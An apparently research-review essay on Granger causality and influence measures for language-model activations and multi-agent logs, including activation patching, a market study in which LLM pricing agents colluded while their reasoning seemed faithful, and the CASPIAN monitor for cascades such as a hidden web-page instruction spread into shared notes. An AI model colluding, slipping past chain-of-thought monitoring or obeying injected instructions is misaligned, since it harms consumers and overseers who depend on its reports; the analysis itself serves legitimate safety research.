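Most current language models are decoders, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so a feature can't affect anything at an earlier token. This design guarantees Granger's assumption that the future cannot cause the past.

The design also rules out many causal links that a test might find. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, so layer 10's output at token 50 depends on layer 9's output at tokens 1 to 50, but not on layer 10's output at token 49. Two features read from the same layer's output therefore can't affect each other at any lag while the model processes a given text. If one helps predict the other, the cause is in earlier layers or in the text. This doesn't hold when the model generates the text, because a feature active at token 49 can influence which word the model generates next,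 and that word becomes the input at token 50.

A better test takes X from an earlier layer and Y from a later one. The standard test omits X's value at the same token, but this test should include it, because much of a layer's computation happens within a single token. Any influence within a token must run from X to Y, since the later layer can't affect the earlier one there.

Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality*, an undated project page, proposes treating layer depth as time. It tests whether an attention head's activation helps predict the activation of a head in a later layer, beyond what the later head's "own history" predicts. That history is the activation of the head with the same number one layer earlier. But head numbering is arbitrary, so head 5 in layer 8 is not a later state of head 5 in layer 7. The page reports no results and warns that shared inputs can produce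 false links.

The most important common input is the text. Suppose X is active on "New" and Y on "York". X's past helps predict Y because "York" often follows "New" in text. But if Y responds to "York" whatever came before it, deleting X would leave Y unchanged.

The usual remedy is to include the common cause, here the text, in both regressions, but this would also hide any real influence of X on Y. With fixed weights, the tokens read so far determine every activation, so once they are all included, X's past adds nothing to the prediction of Y. The transfer entropy given the text would be zero even if X were the only route by which the text affected Y. Including only part of the text, such as the current token, avoids this but leaves the rest of the text as a common cause. The surrogates from other documents can't distinguish real influence from the link through the text, because they break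 both.

### Activations change along the text

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations are stationary. They recorded the activations of two language models reading samples from the Pile, a large collection of English text. At each position, they estimated the intrinsic dimension (roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary) across many texts. It rose steadily with position but stayed nearly constant in an artificial stationary series built for comparison. The correlation between activations a fixed number of tokens apart also depended on their position in the text.

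Position in a text can therefore create false links between features that both become more common as the text goes on, just as training time created false links between the learning agents that never met. But Lubana and colleagues measured whole activation lists, so a particular pair of features may drift much less.

One remedy for drift is much easier to apply to language models than to the learning agents. A researcher can fix a position, say token 200, and run the regression across thousands of texts, with one row per text. The equivalent test for the learning agents needed dozens of separate training runs, but this one only requires running the model on more texts. Fixing the position removes the effect of position but not the effect of the words themselves.

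The forecast of Y may also need a very long history. Lubana and colleagues found that a combination of the previous 500 activations could reproduce up to 80% of the variance of the current one. That figure overstates how predictable the activations are, because the combination is fitted to the same activation it has to match. Even 500 unrelated directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions would reproduce about a quarter of the variance. Still, a test with two or three lags probably misses much of Y's dependence on its own past, and may wrongly attribute it to X.

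Sparse autoencoder features can themselves introduce false causal links. According to Lubana and colleagues, standard sparse autoencoders implicitly assume that tokens are independent and that each has about the same number of active features. When an activation needs more features than the autoencoder allows, two nearly identical activations can be assigned different sets. One feature may then turn off and another turn on although the model's internal state has hardly changed. The first would Granger-cause the second because of how the autoencoder divides the activation space.

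### Long memory from persistent topics

Some of this memory comes from things that stay the same over many tokens, such as a passage's topic. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the memory with an autocorrelation function, the average similarity between a layer's activations at two positions a given number of tokens apart. They first trained a small transformer on artificial sentences of 32 tokens, generated from a tree of hidden symbols. Each symbol at the lowest hidden level governs two tokens, each symbol one level up governs four, and so on.

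In the trained network, the autocorrelation fell in steps, at the lags where the relevant hidden symbols stopped governing the text. In the layer analysed most closely, the persistence of these symbols accounted for 55% to 95% of the autocorrelation, depending on the lag. During training, each step appeared when the network learned the corresponding level of the tree.

The hidden variables behind ordinary text are unknown, so Cagnetta and Acevedo instead used sparse-autoencoder features from five public language models. They measured how many consecutive tokens each feature stayed active. Layers with more persistent features had more autocorrelation. Both quantities tend to rise with depth, so they would correlate even if unrelated. However, the relationship stayed strong after Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted each text's average activation, which removed the steady rise in autocorrelation.

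Cagnetta and Acevedo also removed individual features from the recorded activations. Removing one persistent feature lowered the autocorrelation by 3% to 13%, while removing a feature that was active but not persistent lowered it by at most 0.7%. This shows how much of the autocorrelation lies along one feature's direction. It doesn't show how the model would respond to losing the feature, because they didn't rerun the model without it. They leave open whether layers with longer correlations also pass disturbances further along the text.

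A persistent topic is a hidden common cause in a Granger test, and its strong autocorrelation can make two activations appear to influence each other when neither does. Adding the most persistent features to both of the test's regressions should reduce this confounding, but some will remain because those features measure the topic imperfectly. A long text also contains less evidence than its token count suggests. If two unrelated series each have a correlation of 0.9 between successive values, decaying geometrically with lag, 1,000 tokens provide about as much information about the correlation between the series as 105 independent observations.

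### Learning delayed and same-step relations

Instead of testing existing features in pairs, a researcher can learn the features and their relations together. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, assume that the activation list x(t) is a linear mixture of hidden concepts z(t), and that the concepts follow

zᵢ(t) = Σ Bᵢⱼ(τ) zⱼ(t−τ) + Σ Mᵢⱼ zⱼ(t) + eᵢ(t)

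The first sum runs over all concepts j and lags τ, and the second over concepts at the same token. B holds the delayed relations, and M holds the relations within a token, which must not form a loop. The term e is independent noise. With M set to zero, this would be the regression behind a multivariate Granger test, except that the method also has to discover the concepts.

Many different sets of concepts could produce the same activations, so the method needs conditions that leave only one. Song and colleagues build on earlier proofs that require the following:

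- Given the earlier concepts, every combination of present values is possible, and its probability varies smoothly.
- Changes in earlier concepts alter the distribution of later ones in enough different ways.
- Links are sparse. In particular, no concept has a neighbour that is also linked to all of its other neighbours.
- Two concepts linked within the same token have different sets of delayed causes.

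If the first three conditions hold and the method finds the graph with the fewest links that fits the data, it recovers the concepts up to their order and scale. The fourth makes the causal graph recoverable too. In practice, training minimises the error in reconstructing the activations, plus penalties on the size of the noise and of the entries in B and M.

On artificial data generated from these equations, the method recovered both kinds of relation. With 128 to 1,024 dimensions, the average correlation between the true and recovered concepts was about 0.9. An earlier method that allows nonlinear relations ran out of memory above 200 dimensions.

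The next test used real text with known patterns, such as court rulings in which "APPEALS" comes near the start and "AFFIRMED" near the end. To score each method, Song and colleagues divided the coefficient for the expected pair of concepts by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. Their method scored 19.95 on legal text, 8.63 on XML and 2.66 on email. An ordinary sparse autoencoder followed by a regression scored below 1 on all three. Part of the gap may come from the penalty on B, which pushes most coefficients towards zero and so raises the score of any that stay large.

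They then trained the method on activations for 50 million tokens from one layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, with lags of up to 20 tokens. It linked adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81, and official words such as "senate" to formal verbs such as "deny", with a coefficient of 0.99. Same-step relations were weaker, with coefficients of 0.16 from coding tags to coding content and 0.02 from months to full dates.

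The proofs don't fully cover these results. The main examples use 3,072 concepts, but the layer has only 768 numbers, and no linear map can recover 3,072 arbitrary values from 768. Only a version with 768 concepts matches the theory in this respect. The first condition also fails if taken literally. Given the text so far, the next token is one of about 50,000, so the next activation has at most that many possible values. B and M are also the same at every position, although activations are not stationary.

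Song and colleagues call the relations causal, but did not test whether changing one concept changes another. Because all the concepts come from a single layer, the delayed relations can't be direct effects of one concept on another. They more likely show that "affirmed" tends to follow "appeals" in legal writing and that the layer represents both words. Applying the method to the model's input embeddings, before any layer has combined information from different tokens, would show which relations are already in the text.

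### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another and measures the change in output. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, use sentences such as "Alice gave Bob a book. Bob thanked", which the model should complete with "Alice". The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on this clean prompt and save its activations.
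2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, for example with the two names swapped, and note the score it gives to "Alice".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its saved clean value, and see how far the score for "Alice" rises.

Patching a single component can have a large effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a model that classifies images of sound. Patching one component in the first block raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and restored the original prediction.

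Patching is an intervention, so it avoids the problem of the common input. The second and third steps use the same prompt and differ only in the chosen activation, so that activation causes any change in the output. To check a Granger link from X to Y, a researcher would patch X and measure Y in the later layer instead of the final output. In the "New York" example, changing X would leave Y unchanged, which would show that the link is false.

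A patch can still mislead because the clean value may not fit the corrupted context, several circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on many activations together (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Patching a component and deleting it can also give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simple model. Suppose a network answers "no" when a total score is negative, and two components each contribute −0.5. Deleting one leaves −0.5, so the answer stays "no". But if that component's clean value is +1, patching it in raises the total to +0.5 and changes the answer to "yes". Patching either component can therefore change the answer, even though neither is necessary for the original "no".

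### Observational tests as a cheap screen

The main argument for Granger tests on activations is that they take less compute than patching. Mechanistic Validity notes that the tests need no interventions and work on any recorded activations. One run per text supplies every series, whereas patching needs another run for every component at every position. A researcher could test all the features this way and patch only the promising ones.

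Screening saves less patching than the number of pairs it rules out suggests. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of 3,072 features in one layer affect which of 3,072 in a later layer. There are 9.4 million feature pairs, but patching one earlier feature shows its effect on all the later ones at once, so testing every pair takes 3,072 patched runs for one position in one pair of prompts. If one feature pair in a thousand is linked, and the screen finds 80% of real links with a 5% false-positive rate, about 479,000 feature pairs pass. That is an average of 156 for each earlier feature, so the researcher would still have to patch nearly all the earlier features. The common text would probably raise the false-positive rate above 5%.

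Attribution patching takes less compute than patching every component. It uses gradients to estimate how each patch would change a chosen output, and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all the components. Estimating the effects on many later features takes a backward pass for each feature, so a Granger screen could still save compute there. A Granger screen would also be useful to someone who has the recordings but can't run the model.

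Screening features with Granger tests is useful only if the results agree reasonably well with activation patching, and no published study appears to have measured how often the two methods agree on the same features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It compares the effects of changing features in four language models with the effects predicted from each feature's correlation with the model's answer. For single-feature deletions that had some effect, a linear regression on the feature's activation predicted the direction of the effect in 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model, while a gradient-based estimate was right in 91% to 97%.

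Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no effect as a miss, so the low figures don't mean that the regression was usually wrong about direction. The regression also looked at each feature only at the last token, where many features that mattered at earlier tokens were never active. A Granger test would use those earlier tokens and might do better.

It would still face their more general objection, which they illustrate with two features that always have the same value. If the model uses only the second, the first still predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does nothing. Ordinary text wouldn't reveal this, because the two features never differ. Guo and colleagues prove that observational scores generally can't determine the effect of an intervention that moves activations in directions that ordinary prompts don't.

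In every combination of model and task, deleting a set of features chosen for investigation by the gradient estimate had a larger effect than deleting a set chosen by correlation. The gradient estimate closely matched the effects of small changes to a feature, but for most features it was badly off when the change was five times the largest activation observed.

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri used patching to check a correlation-based screen in GPT-2 Small. They ranked pairs of internal states by correlation, then patched both members of 50 pairs from each group on new prompts. The average influence score was 0.373 for pairs with high correlations, 0.305 for pairs chosen by partial correlation, and 0.122 for random pairs. But the correlations were between the effects of earlier patches, so the screen already depended on interventions. To evaluate a purely observational screen, a researcher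 would have to patch a random sample of the pairs it rejected as well as those it selected, because the links it missed would otherwise go undetected.

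## Who influences whom in records of interacting agents

Records of interacting agents can include everything each agent read before it acted, which should make hidden common causes less of a problem than in most data. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, used such records from a simulated market to study whether a regulator could detect collusion by reading an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. They compared what pricing agents wrote about their decisions with the influences that statistical tests inferred from the agents' prices.

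The study tested nine language models, including GPT-5 and two Claude models. In each run, two or three copies of one model played competing firms for 300 rounds. Every round, each firm saw its own and its competitors' last prices, and its total profit so far. It then reasoned step by step and chose a price between 0 and 4. The firms set their prices at the same time, and the prompts gave them no way to send messages. One prompt asked for the highest long-run profit, and another added that a lower price might attract customers.

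Each unit cost 1 to make. With two firms, the Nash price, at which neither firm could earn more by changing its own price alone, was about 1.47. The two firms together would earn most at about 1.92. With three firms, these prices were 1.37 and 2.00. The collusion score places the firms' average profit between the two benchmarks:

Δ = (average profit − profit at the Nash price) / (profit at the best joint price − profit at the Nash price)

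A score of 0 means the firms earned what they would under ordinary competition, and 1 means they earned as much as if one owner had set all the prices. A negative score means they undercut each other below the Nash price. A high score shows that prices were profitable but not how the firms arrived at them.

### Comparing stated reasons with behaviour

For each two-firm run, Lee and Park built one causal graph from the written reasoning and another from the numbers:

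1. For the stated graph, a separate language model read the reasoning from each round and listed its causal claims, such as "my competitor's price affects my demand". A claim became a link if it appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds.
2. For the behavioural graph, they ran Granger tests with up to five lags, and also PCMCI+, which searches for a small set of past values to condition on. A pair of variables became a link if either method found one at the 5% level.
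3. They kept only the four variables that appeared in the stated graphs of every model: the firm's own price, its competitor's price, its own demand and its own profit.
4. They counted the linked pairs, ignoring direction, and calculated the overlap:

overlap = pairs linked in both graphs / pairs linked in at least one

If the stated graph links five pairs and the behavioural graph links four, with three pairs in common, the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. A combined score also accounts for how often the shared links point the same way, and equals 1 when the graphs are identical. Lee and Park checked the claim extraction by hand on 40 pieces of reasoning, where it scored an F1 of 0.90. Most of the false claims it extracted were real claims assigned the wrong cause.

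The method for three firms was simpler. The stated network has a link from firm A to firm B if A's reasoning mentions B's price or strategy often enough. The behavioural network comes from Granger tests on the six ordered pairs of price series. The overlap is again the number of links that appear in both networks divided by the number that appear in at least one.

| Model | Collusion, two firms | Collusion, three firms | Combined graph score, two firms | Network overlap, three firms |
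|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | not tested | 0.68 | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

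Of the nine models, GPT-5 gave stated reasons that best matched its inferred behaviour, but it still earned more than the competitive profit in both markets. Sonnet colluded most, and its stated reasons matched its inferred behaviour fairly poorly. Across all nine, the rank correlation between the collusion score and the combined graph score was −0.30 (p = 0.43), but nine models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

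Lee and Park also compared each agent's stated intent with its actions. They labelled the reasoning in each round competitive, cooperative or neutral from its wording, and gave the price the same labels according to whether it was below, above or close to the competitor's last price, respectively. They scored the difference between the two sets of labels from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Haiku scored 0.03, Sonnet 0.10 and GPT-5 0.23, and the Claude models priced cooperatively when they wrote of cooperating.

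Lee and Park conclude from these results that faithful reasoning and collusive pricing can coexist, so monitoring the chain of thought is not enough by itself. Sonnet's cooperative language and high prices support this without any Granger test, but a monitor that looked for such language could have flagged Sonnet. The claim that GPT-5 reasons faithfully while colluding depends much more on the inferred graphs.

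### The scale of the collusion scores

The two-firm collusion scores appear to use the wrong profit benchmarks. The benchmark prices of 1.47 and 1.92 fit the demand formula's price sensitivity of 0.25, but Lee and Park calculate the profits at those prices in their appendix as if the sensitivity were 1. This gives profits of 0.183 and 0.316 instead of 0.223 and 0.337. Firms charging the Nash price would therefore score about 0.30 instead of 0, and the highest possible score would be about 1.16 instead of 1. Lee and Park report scores of up to 1.161 for single rounds, which supports this explanation.

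On a corrected scale, Sonnet scores about 0.79, GPT-5 0.30, Haiku 0.08 and Mistral −0.14. Sonnet and GPT-5 still priced clearly above the competitive level, Haiku barely did, and Mistral did not. The three-firm benchmarks need almost no correction. Lee and Park report that collusion weakened in GPT-5 and both Claude models when a third firm joined, but on the corrected scale GPT-5's score hardly changes and Haiku's rises. Small differences are weak evidence because there were only three runs per prompt with three firms. Sonnet's scores under the profit prompt, for example, averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.69.

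### How reliable the inferred links are

A high overlap in the two-firm graphs doesn't necessarily show that an agent described its own decisions correctly. The simulator's formulas directly connect four of the six pairs of variables, since demand depends on both prices, and profit depends on the firm's own price and its demand. An agent that mentions these textbook relations can score well whatever determines its prices. The link between the two firms' prices, which matters most for collusion, is only one of the six. A useful baseline would be the overlap between one model's reasoning and another model's prices, but Lee and Park don't report it.

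They argue that hidden common causes are unlikely because the simulator logs the full state behind each decision. Costs are fixed and known, and there are no unrecorded demand shocks or private signals. This is a good argument, and few records of real markets could support it. But logging a common cause helps only if the test uses it, and the three-firm tests use just two price series at a time. If A and B both follow firm C but A reacts sooner, the test can show a false link from A to B because it leaves out C's price.

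Lee and Park did not correct the links for multiple testing. They mention an adjusted threshold only for comparisons between models. If six independent tests each have a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false link is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The two-firm graphs have twelve ordered pairs, which raises the chance to 46% for the Granger tests alone. Accepting a link when either method finds it raises the chance further, to 71% if PCMCI+ had the same error rate per pair and its errors were independent of the Granger test's. The true figure is probably lower, because the two methods analyse the same data and their errors will overlap.

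The paper describes PCMCI+ as a cross-check on the Granger links and reports that the two methods agreed on most pairs. A cross-check would keep only the links that both methods found. Even then, agreement would not rule out errors caused by drift, because both methods assume stationarity.

Multiple testing can't explain most of the links in the three-firm markets. With no influence and no drift, about 35 of the 48 runs should have produced an empty network, but only three did. Drift could explain many more of the links. Lee and Park report no test for drift, although they describe price paths that clearly drift. In one GPT-5 run, a price war broke out midway and prices then recovered. In a Llama run, prices fell throughout.

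Suppose two firms ignore each other, and each lowers its price steadily from 1.90 to 1.50 over 300 rounds, with independent random variation around that path (standard deviation 0.1). Each firm's last price is a noisy measurement of how far the decline has gone, so using both firms' last prices gives a better forecast than using one. With one lag, the F statistic is about 45 in both directions, far above the 5% threshold of 3.9. With five lags it is about 5, still above the threshold of 2.2. With three such firms, all six tests would usually be significant, although no firm influenced another. All six links were significant in five of GPT-5's six runs, and in no run of any other model.

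Sonnet's prices may have produced few links for the opposite reason. In the run that Lee and Park plot, Sonnet's prices settled near the best joint price within 20 rounds and stayed there, which left little variation for the tests to use. In a run that they examine link by link, Sonnet mentioned every competitor in its reasoning, but the tests found only one link. When the reasoning mentions every competitor, the stated network is complete, so the overlap depends only on how many Granger tests are significant. GPT-5's higher overlap may therefore mean only that its prices moved more.

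The overlap figures also don't follow from the definition. Six matching links out of six should give 1, but Lee and Park list 0.68 for a GPT-5 run with that result. GPT-5 mentioned every competitor in its reasoning in all six runs, so its average should be at least 0.83, not 0.59. The arrows may not be comparable either. If A mentions B because A reacts to B's price, the influence runs from B to A, but the stated arrow runs from A to B. The mismatch makes no difference when every possible arrow is present, but it could distort the scores of the other models.

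### What a shared base model can and cannot do

All the firms in a run use the same language model, but this possible hidden common cause does not by itself create a lagged link between them. The model's weights stay fixed throughout the run, so they can't help forecast changes from one round to the next, and the intercept in each regression already absorbs their effect on the average price. The agents also sample their words separately.

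Firms run by copies of the same model can appear to influence each other when an input to the model changes. The copies tend to respond to the same news in the same way, so if one copy gets the news a round earlier, its price will help to forecast the other's. The firms' prices may also move in similar ways without any news. Each firm's prompt shows its total profit, which rises in almost every round as long as the firm sells above cost. If the model tends to experiment less as profits accumulate, all the copies will start to vary their prices less at around the same time.

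The base model would also be a common cause if a researcher pooled runs from different models. Firms run by Sonnet charge high prices and firms run by Llama charge low ones, so one firm's price would help identify the model used in that run, and therefore help predict the other firm's price.

Lee and Park could check for false links from a common path by pairing a firm from one run with a firm from another, as Papadopoulos and Psannis did. An intervention would test influence more directly. Each prompt contains only a few numbers, so a researcher could change the competitor's last price, keep everything else the same, and see how the model's next price changes. Lee and Park propose testing agents with hypothetical competitor prices as a future safeguard, but not as a check on their own graphs.

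### Semantic transfer entropy

Prices are already numbers, but most agents communicate in text. Sorting messages into a few types discards most of their content. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use a language model to forecast the text itself. Their measure, semantic transfer entropy, is how much better the model predicts one speaker's next message when it can see the other speaker's recent messages. For an influence from Y to X, it is the average of

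log₂ p(X's next message | the whole conversation) − log₂ p(X's next message | the conversation without Y's recent messages)

divided by the number of tokens in X's message. Both terms include X's own earlier messages, as in ordinary transfer entropy, and those of any other speakers.

Goodall and colleagues calculate the second term by leaving Y's messages in the text but preventing the tokens of X's next message from attending to them. Deleting the messages would also change how the model represents every reply to them. A third speaker's response to Y still reflects what Y wrote, so the measure captures only Y's direct contribution. They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the forecasting model, and the main results were similar with two other models.

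Two of the three datasets used to test this measure had human speakers. The third was a set of 3,000 dialogues written by GPT-5-nano, in which each speaker was either flexible or rigid in their thinking. Flexible speakers had a slightly higher transfer entropy to their partners (0.52 bits per token) than rigid ones (0.46). However, GPT-5-nano wrote each whole dialogue from a single prompt that told it how each character should behave, so no separate agents were talking to each other.

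In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, the transfer from persuader to persuadee was 1.70 bits per token, against 0.05 in the other direction. This means that knowing the persuader's messages makes each token of the reply about three times as probable, on average. But the measure did not predict who donated (p = 0.84). A persuader's question can make the reply easier to predict without changing the other person's mind. In 133 therapy sessions, the transfer from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits in low-quality sessions, of which there were only 23, and 0.76 in high-quality ones. This difference fits the idea that good therapists in this style of therapy follow the client's lead.

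Blocking attention may inflate estimates of semantic transfer entropy. For a related measure on student essays, Goodall and colleagues compared blocking attention to a text with removing it entirely. Blocking gave estimates 5.4 to 5.8 bits per token higher. They attribute the difference to sequence length and argue that it can't affect semantic transfer entropy, which compares two sequences of equal length. But by their formulas, the blocked essay comparisons also used sequences of equal length. The distortion may be much smaller in conversations, where X's own messages remain visible. Blocking an equally long stretch of other text would help measure the distortion.

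Goodall and colleagues state that a causal interpretation needs the same assumptions as Granger causality. A researcher could reduce false links from a shared input, such as a search result that both agents read, by including that input in the text given to the forecasting model.

### Exposure is not influence

A record of who received which message can rule out some direct influences, because an agent cannot respond directly to a message it never received. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two graphs to separate exposure from influence. The exposure graph has an arrow from A to B if B received a message from A. The realised-influence graph shows how much weight B gives to A's opinion when forming its own. Every arrow in the realised-influence graph must also be in the exposure graph, but an agent may receive many messages and use only a few.

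In their model, each source gets a score that combines the reader's exposure to it with its standing in the network. The weight of source j for reader i is then

C(i,j) = s(i,j)^(1/β) / Σₖ s(i,k)^(1/β)

where s is the score and β is the width of the reader's attention. Take three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1 the weights equal the scores. At β = 0.3 the top source gets 81% of the weight, and at β = 3 it gets 39%. The same exposure graph can therefore produce a group that follows one agent or a group that combines many opinions.

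These weights come from an assumed formula, not from observing how agents respond. In the experiments with real language models, Liu and colleagues also used the weights to decide which peers' messages each agent saw. The researchers can measure how far the agents' opinions differ from the formula's predictions, but their work gives no way to infer influence from an ordinary log.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) analyses a group task in which agents select cards. It regresses each choice on the agent's previous choice, the average choice of its peers, its choice before the discussion and how far the run has progressed. Language models' choices followed their peers' choices more closely than people's did. Including progress should reduce false links caused by choices drifting over the run. But an agent might still move towards its peers' choice because all of them are working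 out the same answer from the same evidence.

### Deleting messages and blocking attention

Researchers can separate influence from independent agreement by changing what an agent reads. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) did this with three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. Three copies of the same model answered each question separately, then read one another's responses and answered again. In the control condition, called reflection, the agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing their peers' responses.

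The reflection runs show how much agents can agree without any influence. Batra and colleagues measured how strongly the three agents' correctness was correlated, and converted this into a number of independent voters:

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. If the agents are right and wrong independently, n is 3, and if they are always right or wrong together, n is 1. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, n was between 1.70 and 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. These agents never communicated, but they shared a model and a question. With debate, n fell to between 1.02 and 1.07. Communication therefore made the agents much less independent, but a researcher who saw only the debate might have attributed all of their agreement to it.

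Batra and colleagues measured the effect of a single message in cases where an agent had just read a peer who disagreed with it. They edited the prompt and recorded how the model's preference between the two answers changed. Compared with a prompt containing no peer messages, the peer's answer alone raised the odds of Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models, preferring the peer's answer over the agent's own by a factor of about 1.8. The peer's reasoning without its final answer raised them by a factor of about 3.7.

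The label on a message mattered as well as its content. When the experimenters swapped labels so that a peer's response appeared to be the agent's own, the odds of the agent giving the answer that response supported rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the response to another place in the prompt made almost no difference.

Next, they left the peer's message in the prompt but prevented the agent from attending to it. They compared this with replacing the message with neutral text of the same length. The reduction in the peer's influence from blocking was 80% of the reduction from replacement in Qwen, 117% in Gemma-4-E4B and 132% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen figure is lower because 24 of its 32 layers carry information forward in a running state that an attention block can't reach. The figures above 100% suggest that blocking probably also disturbed the model in other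 ways. As a control, they blocked an equally long part of the agent's own earlier response. This increased the peer's influence by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma, so blocking text in general does not explain the reduction.

Semantic transfer entropy also depends on blocking attention, but in a model that forecasts the conversation without taking part in it. It therefore measures only how useful one speaker's text is for predicting another's. Batra and colleagues blocked attention in the agent making the decision, so their result is an effect on that agent.

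The experiments are also relevant to the pricing study's use of stated reasoning. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. In many cases, then, the agent reached its new answer before writing the reasoning for it, so the reasoning can't have produced the change, though it may still describe the cause correctly.

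Other experiments insert false messages instead of deleting real ones. Across 23 models, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that one peer asserting a wrong answer reversed 11.2% of a model's correct answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Four peers giving the same wrong answer reversed 22.8%. Most of these reversals were to the answer the peers had given, which suggests that the models adopted it and were not just confused.

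These experiments show that the inserted text changed the answer, but not that the model was responding to a peer. When four peers agree, the prompt also contains the same claim four times. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues that most of the conformity such tests measure would occur without any speaker, because repetition alone can change a model's choice. The distinction matters little for finding out whether deleting a message would change the outcome. It matters more for deciding how to reduce the influence, since hiding the agents' names would do little if the repeated claims stayed in the prompt.

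## Influence estimates as an alarm in multi-agent systems

The pricing study analysed 300 rounds after its markets had closed. A monitor for a team of agents has only a few turns to judge from, because it must raise the alarm in time to prevent damage. It also repeats its test after every turn, so with a 5% false-positive rate per turn and independent errors, 64% of harmless 20-turn runs would have at least one false alarm.

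*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for these conditions. The monitor looks for cascades, in which an error or a malicious instruction enters through one agent, spreads to others and grows stronger as they reuse it. For example, a research agent might copy a hidden instruction from a web page into the team's shared notes, and a coding agent might then follow it. Because each message may look harmless, the monitor estimates how strongly each agent is affecting the others and tracks how the pattern changes, instead of trying to judge whether a message is malicious.

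### From a log to an influence matrix

CASPIAN sorts the events in the log into four channels:

- messages between agents;
- memory, when one agent reads or reuses something another has stored;
- tools, when one agent's tool call or its output reaches another;
- execution, meaning run-time behaviour such as response time, tokens used and errors.

Each event has a source agent and a target agent. A group message counts as a separate event for every agent that can see it. A graph records which agents could affect which others through at least one channel, and CASPIAN discards events that don't fit the graph.

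For each possible link from agent i to agent j, it then computes a score in each channel:

score = I(uᵢ(t); vⱼ(t) | hⱼ(t−1))

This is a conditional mutual information, like transfer entropy. Here u is a list of numbers describing the source's activity in turn t, v describes the target's activity, and h is a running average of the target's earlier activity in that channel, weighted towards recent turns. CASPIAN predicts v from h, then measures how closely u is related to the prediction error. The score is low if the target carries on as before, even if the two agents resemble each other.

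To save time, the program converts the numbers to ranks and treats them as Gaussian, so it needs only their covariances. This makes the score close to a linear Granger measure, by the equivalence that Barnett and colleagues proved. But u and v come from the same turn, so the direction of a link depends on the log's record of who sent what to whom, not on one series preceding the other.

A few turns give very little data for estimating the covariance matrix of u, v and h, which would have 300 separate entries even if each had only eight numbers. CASPIAN steadies the estimate by shrinking it towards a simple default, so early scores may depend heavily on that default. Venkatesh and colleagues report no surrogate test or null control that would show what scores unlinked agents receive.

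They argue that conditioning on the target's history reduces false links from shared prompts. This should help when the prompt stays the same, but not when both agents receive a new input, such as a search result, because the target's history could not have predicted it. In the execution channel, a slow server could create a false link by delaying both agents.

CASPIAN combines the channels into an influence matrix, with a row for each source and a column for each target. It then divides each entry by the square root of the product of the source's total outgoing influence and the target's total incoming influence, so that busy agents don't dominate.

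### The alarm signals for two agents

The alarm depends on the matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂. Roughly, λ₁ is the strength of the main pattern of influence in the team, and λ₂ is the strength of the next pattern, independent of the first. With two agents and no links from an agent to itself, λ₁ and λ₂ are the larger and smaller of the two scores. Dividing by the totals would set both scores to about 1 here, so the example uses the undivided matrix.

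| | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's influence on coder | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Coder's influence on planner | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| λ₁ | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| λ₂ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total, λ₁ + λ₂ | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Coupling ratio, λ₂ / λ₁ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gap, 1 − ratio | 0.8 | 0.5 |

CASPIAN goes on watch when the total rises, the gap shrinks and λ₁ rises. All three happen at turn 5. If the planner's influence had jumped to 0.9 while the coder's stayed at 0.1, the gap would have widened to 0.89 and the watch would have stayed off. The rule is meant to ignore one-sided bursts of activity and react when agents begin to reinforce each other. But two agents productively correcting each other's code could also produce the numbers in the table.

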